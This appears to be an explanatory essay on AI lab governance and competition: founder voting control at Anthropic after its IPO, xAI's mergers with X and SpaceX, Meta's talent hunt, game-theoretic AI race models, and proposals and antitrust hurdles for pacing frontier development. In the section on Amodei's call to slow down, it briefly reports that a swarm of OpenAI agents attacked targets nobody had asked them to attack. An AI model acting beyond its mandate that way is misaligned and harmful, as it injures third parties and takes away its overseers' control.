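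The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. If they cannot agree, the vote follows the split among Class A holders. A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Class F starts to expire when only two founders or their successors remain, and Lichtenberg puts the waiting period at 90 days.

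Until then, a shrinking group controls the same number of votes. A majority falls from four when the group has seven members to two when it has three, so if the Amodeis were among the last three, the brother and sister could direct 50.1% of the vote by themselves. The reference to successors also means the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers.

The Trust gains the most once Class F is gone, and its power is likely to be greatest then, after the people who designed it have left. It would still elect four directors, while ordinary shareholders would elect the other three without a founders' bloc to outvote them. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Shareholders would therefore need more time to replace even the directors they elect.

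For now, the founders also have some influence over the appointment of trustees. Because one holder controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and it has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus that credits a bot as co-author, reports that trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. The notice gives her an opportunity to object but no veto.

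### The money and the compute commitments

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, under the symbol ANT. The company sold them at $83 each and closed the offering the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering raised $93.5 billion, $91.6 billion for the company and the rest for existing shareholders. At the same time, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Zinner, Anthropic keeps about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

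News reports give different valuations for Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at a higher share price, $97. The two figures must be based on different share counts. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable and other public purposes. This implies roughly 17 billion shares before the offering and 18.4 billion after it, which at $83 each supports the $1.5 trillion figure. The lower figure probably leaves out the non-voting stock.

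Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. A reported loss of about $80 billion came from accounting rules that counted its convertible notes as a larger debt as the stock rose. In the first half of the year, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

But it had promised to spend a great deal. Three totals for its commitments have appeared:

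- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion and describe it as future leases for compute and infrastructure.
- Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion for all compute commitments in the October filing.
- Zinner gives about $900 billion from the final prospectus in November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

The first figure covers only leases. Labs also sign contracts for cloud services and chips, which would account for most of the difference between $417 billion and $800 billion. The last figure is three weeks newer and includes some commitments that are not for compute. Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $417 billion, but the total depends on which commitments are counted.

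The payments run for many years, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so it would have to keep growing to cover these payments from sales, before paying its staff. The $117 billion from the offering, added to the $131 billion it already had, would cover about three and a half years of payments at the first year's rate, though that rate will probably rise.

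Investors had already promised some of the new money. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount. The chip maker AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier promise. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to help finance the rent on it, bought about $1 billion of the shares.

After the offering and the private sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, worth around $220 billion at the offer price, and Google owned 13.4%, worth around $200 billion. Neither can vote on general matters. But Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that no supplier is known to have used these rights to put pressure on the company. The rights would matter most if Anthropic's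 revenue fell short, or if it decided to stop training models while it still owed money for the machines.

### How the design has held up

Anthropic has done better than OpenAI on its legal form and its investors' votes. It has raised more than $250 billion without changing its legal form or giving any supplier a veto over its structure. This is partly because of choices it made in 2021. It could sell ordinary equity from the beginning, so investors never had a reason to demand that it restructure, and it had no cap on profits to remove.

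Luck also helped. Anthropic nearly always had more than one rich company wanting to invest, and it priced its shares above the expected range even though buyers would get almost no influence. A company that depended on one large backer, as OpenAI did in 2019, might have had to offer investors better terms.

The founders' new votes are hard to attribute to competition. No investor is reported to have demanded them, and the Trust already controlled enough seats to stop shareholders from taking over the board. Such arrangements are also common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The founders may sincerely think they are the best guardians of the mission, and the filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. Musk had similar reasons for wanting control in 2017.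 Anthropic's arrangement divides the power among seven people who have worked together for years, and none of them can use it alone.

Competition did more damage to the safety policy. The Trust could not or did not stop the company from loosening its promise to pause, and no trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with the change. But a structure that protects directors from shareholders does not stop them from loosening a policy if they conclude that the company has to keep up with its rivals.

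The Trust has also never faced a crisis like that of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and briefly considered putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of both labs. If directors chosen by the Trust tried to dismiss Amodei, they would need to persuade employees who had joined because of him, could easily find work elsewhere and held stock in a company worth over a trillion dollars. OpenAI's directors failed to keep Altman out even though they had a stronger legal position, since nobody at their company had a formal right to overrule them.

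## Two late entrants: xAI and Meta, 2023–2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI work in 2025 after its models had fallen behind. Both men already controlled large companies, and neither answered to a nonprofit board. Their choices therefore show how leaders act under heavy competition when hardly anyone can overrule them.

### A benefit corporation for about a year

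Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. That purpose is vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and doesn't mention AI. But Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish a report.

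By May 2024 xAI had given up this status without announcing it. CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later. In August 2024, Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

Competition for capital is a weak explanation for the change. Investors in the $6 billion funding round that xAI announced later in May 2024 may have preferred an ordinary corporation, but none is reported to have asked for one, and Anthropic was raising billions as a PBC at the time. PBC status had not limited Musk's voting power, so dropping it mostly freed him from an annual report and a duty that few people could have enforced.

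### The merger with X

On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for stock. According to Bensinger's *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. On those figures, X's owners received about 29% of the combined company. An xAI investor said Musk had not asked investors to approve the deal.

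xAI gained a stream of new posts to train on, a large audience for its chatbot, Grok, and some revenue. It did not gain much money for computers, and it took on X's debt. The clearest winners were the people who had helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022, since they now owned part of a fast-growing AI company. Including debt, the price was $1 billion more than Musk's group had paid, which the analyst Gil Luria thought was no coincidence. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whose companies were the second-largest investors in both firms, said he had requested the deal.

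The merger helped xAI compete, but it also let Musk rescue an investment that had gone badly. He was on both sides of the sale, and no independent buyer tested either valuation.

### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Those valuations gave xAI's owners about a fifth of the combined company. Ten months earlier, Musk had estimated that xAI and X together were worth $113 billion.

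Musk said the reason was computing in space, where solar power is nearly constant. He predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. Others in the industry doubt this. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he would "be surprised if people move from land to low-Earth orbit" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*).

The deal also had a simpler, financial reason. The analysis *xAI Blasts Off* argues that the deal's most direct effect was to give xAI access to SpaceX's revenue and, soon, to the stock market. The accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show how much xAI needed both.

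| Business, 2025 | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| AI, including X | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |

Starlink's profit did not cover the AI business's loss, let alone its spending on data centres. SpaceX had raised a little over $9 billion of equity since 2002 to build its rockets and satellites, and the AI business spent more than that on equipment and buildings in 2025 alone. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent another $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending.

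### The listing and Musk's votes

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, and trading was due to start on 12 June 2026, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) reported that the sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion. The IPO was the largest American listing until Anthropic's five months later. SpaceX put AI computing first among its uses for the money in the prospectus.

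Musk raised this money without giving up control. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. After the listing, he held about 46% of all shares and 82.4% of the votes. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*.

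He could keep this power with far fewer shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so the total number of Class B shares falls each time Musk sells some. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than 477 million, less than 4% of the company, to choose most of the board.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that SpaceX issued him but that he hasn't yet earned. A billion of them become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. At the offer price, that billion was worth $135 billion, well above the $80 billion that, according to OpenAI, he wanted in 2017 for a Mars city.

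Shareholders have few ways to object. The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) lists three constraints on them: mandatory arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court; tighter rules on shareholder proposals; and Texas corporate law. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that this should worry even investors who think nobody could run SpaceX better. Musk may take for himself any business opportunity that comes to the company, and he doesn't have to devote a set amount of time to SpaceX. If he died, his control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name. OpenAI's founders had raised the same question of succession with him in 2017.

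Competition explains why xAI needed SpaceX's money, but not these terms. Musk was running SpaceX long before it had an AI business, and he would probably have wanted the same votes if it had only made rockets. Investors accepted the terms because they wanted the shares. The terms suggest that Sutskever and Brockman had reason to want a written time limit on any Musk majority at OpenAI, though they don't prove what he would have done with that majority.

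### The Tesla plan, carried out elsewhere

In 2018 Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, which would pay for its research. xAI has a very similar arrangement within SpaceX, where Starlink provides the cash. SpaceX was a better choice because Starlink makes a large profit, while Tesla was losing money in 2018. Tesla still invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the merger with SpaceX.

Even so, Starlink's profits could not pay for a frontier lab, so SpaceX had to sell stock to the public. A lab inside the Tesla of 2018 would probably have run short of money much sooner. The main difference was that OpenAI's founders could and did refuse Musk, while xAI's outside investors had no comparable power to stop him from merging xAI with his other companies.

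Money and control have not put xAI in the lead. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Musk could take the machines back fairly quickly if Grok needed them. By November SpaceX was also renting computers to Google, and Musk had reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to a second-hand account in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but his company now supplies computing power to both Google and Anthropic, OpenAI's strongest independent rival.

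### The trade-secret suit

xAI also tried to stop its knowledge from leaving with its staff. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who had moved there took confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. The second version centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

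Lin dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means xAI cannot file the same claims again, though it can appeal. She ruled before any trial that xAI's allegations were insufficient. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* describes the flaw as a failure to "plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling doesn't establish whether Li took anything, but it does show that a lab can do little in court about a departure unless it has evidence against the new employer. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so labs there have to keep people mainly by making them want to stay.

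### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI labs, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta received a 49% stake without voting rights. Google and OpenAI, which had been Scale's customers, soon moved work elsewhere because they did not want a supplier so close to Meta.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He named eleven other recruits, seven of them from OpenAI.

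Sam Altman had said on a podcast that month that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was misrepresenting the offers. He said only a few senior people could get such sums, and not as signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

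Newspapers reported several individual pay packages, mostly citing unnamed sources. These reports are better evidence than Altman's claim because they concern particular people, but none of the contracts is public.

| Person | Previous employer | Reported package | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | More than $200 million over several years | Joined in July 2025 |
| Matt Deitke | Vercept, a start-up he co-founded | About $250 million over four years | Joined after refusing about half as much |
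| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines, a lab he co-founded | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Refused, then joined in October 2025 |

Meta called the description of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", and what he eventually accepted is unclear. In 2016, when OpenAI was trying to hire him, Facebook was paying him $800,000 a year. The packages were mostly stock, so their value depended on Meta's share price and on how long people stayed. Altman was probably wrong about the form of the offers and how common they were, but his figure was the right order of magnitude for a handful of people.

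By August Meta had hired about 50 researchers and engineers for the new unit. More than 20 came from OpenAI and only two from Anthropic, according to press counts. This fits the idea that a sense of mission helps a lab keep its staff, but Meta may simply have approached more people at OpenAI, which was much larger. At least two of the recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit, mostly sparing the highly paid new recruits, and Yann LeCun, who had led its research since 2013, left soon afterwards to start his own company.

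### How other labs responded

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" and promised to revise pay. In August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about a thousand researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its employees. The largest were worth millions of dollars, and OpenAI paid them over two years to give people a reason to stay.

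OpenAI also changed its rules on vesting, the process by which employees gradually earn their shares. New staff once had to stay a year before earning any. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025, before Meta's campaign, and dropped the waiting period that December. The change makes joining OpenAI less risky, but employees also lose less by leaving early.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person far more than an equally good colleague whom Zuckerberg happened not to contact. Few people left, which made the policy easier to keep.

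Only labs with valuable equity could respond as OpenAI did, and OpenAI could not have done so in 2016, when it had no shares. The contest therefore strengthened the case for ordinary shares that staff can sell, just as OpenAI was negotiating its recapitalisation. But OpenAI had decided to restructure long before the first bonuses, so Meta's campaign cannot have caused that decision.

Small labs were more exposed to poaching, since a few departures could change who ran them. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had co-founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligence without selling products along the way. Sutskever refused, but Meta then hired Daniel Gross, his co-founder and the lab's chief executive, and Sutskever had to take over the job.

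Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had a similar problem. Murati could reportedly outvote the rest of its board, which protected her from investors but didn't stop her colleagues from leaving. In July 2025 she said that none of her staff had accepted Meta's offers, but Tulloch left three months later. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

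### From open to closed models

Meta had long attracted researchers and developers by releasing its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model on their own computers. From 2023 Meta released its Llama models this way, although the licence excluded its largest competitors. Meta has not released the weights of its 2026 Muse models, so people can use them only through Meta's services.

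In a July 2024 open letter, Zuckerberg gave mainly commercial reasons for releasing model weights. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model the way it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. It also did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. He also argued that open models would be safer, since more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

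The timing of that change points more towards competition than safety. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta delayed the largest version because it performed poorly. By July the leaders of the new unit were discussing whether to abandon that model and build a closed one, according to the New York Times. Companies don't usually worry that a weak model is too powerful to release. Safety could still justify the change, since nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta might stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed enough to make this irresponsible.

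Cost probably mattered too. Meta was spending far more on researchers and data centres than when it released the first Llama, so it had more reason to charge for the results and less reason to let rivals copy them. A company that is behind loses little by giving its models away and may weaken the leaders' businesses, but it has more to lose once it has spent billions to catch up.

Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, so no investor could have forced or blocked the change. Developers who had built products on Llama had no say either. They can keep using the versions they downloaded, but Meta was never obliged to give them later ones.

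## Attempts by competing labs to slow down together, 2018–2026

Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to slow their own labs down, but they can't slow their competitors. A lab that becomes more careful alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes such agreements hard.

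In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer lab that was close to AGI, but the promise bound only OpenAI.

### A race between two labs

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple model to show how sensible teams can end up taking terrible risks. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

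A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Lab A has a capability of 1, Lab B has 0.8, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If both choose complete safety, A wins and nothing goes wrong, which is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. If B cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it wins instead, with a nearly 80% chance of success, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to almost 0.8. A then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and B can cut again.

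The cutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.4. To beat A, B would now have to go below 0.2, but winning with less than a 20% chance of success is worth no more to B than letting A win with a 40% chance. So A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and B's from 0.5 to 0.2. Both would have preferred complete safety, but B gains by cutting its precautions as long as A keeps all of its own.

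In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| A's lead over B | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

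Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, since teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart and cut more corners if they learn they are close.

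To reduce the pressure to cut safety, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposed that every lab pledge in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose labs A and B value a donated dollar three-quarters as much as a dollar of their own profit. If both pledge two-thirds of the prize, B no longer gains by being less safe than A, and both can choose complete safety. OpenAI's profit cap might have had a similar effect on its rivals, but no other leading lab adopted one and OpenAI removed its own in 2025.

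Real companies differ from these teams in important ways. They release one AI system after another, so the race has no single finish, and they can watch their rivals and respond. Precautions don't always slow them down, since customers will pay for a reliable system. A lab in second place could also cause a disaster, which can't happen in the model. The people who run AI labs disagree about how dangerous their choices are, whereas the teams in the model all know this exactly.

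### What newer models add

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each choose when to stop development for good. If the danger is small compared with the profit from better technology, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other does too. Firms that can see each other's decisions immediately will stop before going too far. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, each would rather stop second, and they may race until there is a disaster.

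*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again. This lets profit-seeking firms restrain each other without a government, provided the risk is high enough. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new models before release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This concern is realistic because AI labs use their best models internally before selling them.

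*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much three racing labs could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down together. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less than they would under the common rule.

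Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every advance immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs have become more secretive. DeepMind now holds back papers, and Meta no longer releases the weights of its best models.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, but the finding is relevant to AI labs because Meta and xAI have both spent heavily to catch up.

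### The letter and Amodei's call

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that labs might be close to automating AI research, and that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386.

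The signers included senior leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But they asked for the ability to slow down later and did not commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, a member of OpenAI's founding team who had moved to Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever warned in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

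Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for labs to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough that researchers can learn how alignment fails by studying them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that a race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

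Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which would let others check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down but doesn't itself slow development. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such checks make restraint easier to sustain.

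Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon said they supported the idea, even though they had spent years competing and, in some cases, suing each other. But supporting a coordinated slowdown commits a lab to little until someone proposes a binding limit, and a lab that is behind may welcome a chance to catch up.

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs can move. It may make development safer, but in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

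### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's October S-1 offered little more. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company would accept the evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had set a similar condition in an earlier essay, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic's legal form doesn't require this condition, because its stated public benefit purpose in the S-1 is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Its directors evidently thought that slowing alone would hurt the company too much or achieve too little.

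Anthropic did slightly more a month later, on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

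Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining (the main stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

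Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, a lab can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain and not independent of each other. But on either estimate, the proposed law would delay superintelligence by months, not the year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

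Investors didn't seem worried. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Perhaps investors would have reacted differently to a delay that cost the company its lead.

### Competition law

US competition law may prohibit labs from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Lawfare describes an agreement among labs to pause as a hard case because it could prevent a catastrophe but would also keep better products from customers.

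*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that a lab that pauses entirely on its own is unlikely to break competition law, because there is no agreement with other labs. A contract among labs is riskier. Competition law is therefore most tolerant of unilateral pauses, which labs have the least reason to make.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit by subscribers who alleged that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers sued within days of Amodei's first essay. Public statements of support for a slowdown do not prove that the companies agreed to one, but a suit like this gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talks.

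Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In April, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had said he was open to "creative solutions" but that his team had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

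Amodei had acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law like the one he outlined in November would largely avoid the problem, because labs don't conspire with one another by obeying the same statute. The subscribers themselves said they did not object to companies asking for regulation. But labs can't use this solution until Congress acts.

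### Regulatory capture, China and stopping alone

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), by contrast, wants stronger regulation but doesn't trust the head of the leading AI company to design it.

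Although Anthropic could benefit from rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would bind the leader most and give the others time to catch up. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and says that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits, whereas a company seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

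China is a harder problem, because American law doesn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect that lead with export controls on chips. This is a good answer for a slowdown of months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

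Other critics think a lab that believed in the danger would stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

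In the race model, the effect of one lab dropping out depends on whether the new leader has a close rival. In the example with two labs, if A commits to complete safety and lets B win, B can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to about 20%, and A's expected payoff is still about 0.4. But if there is also a Lab C with a capability of 0.75, B leads C by only 0.05 once A drops out, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Anthropic has several close competitors, so its position is more like the second case, although Gan's finding that rivals partly slow down suggests that the outcome need not be as bad.

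Anthropic justifies racing by its influence on other labs. This is a stronger argument against leaving the race than against slowing down by more than 14 days. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's example still has some influence when it isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep some of that influence.
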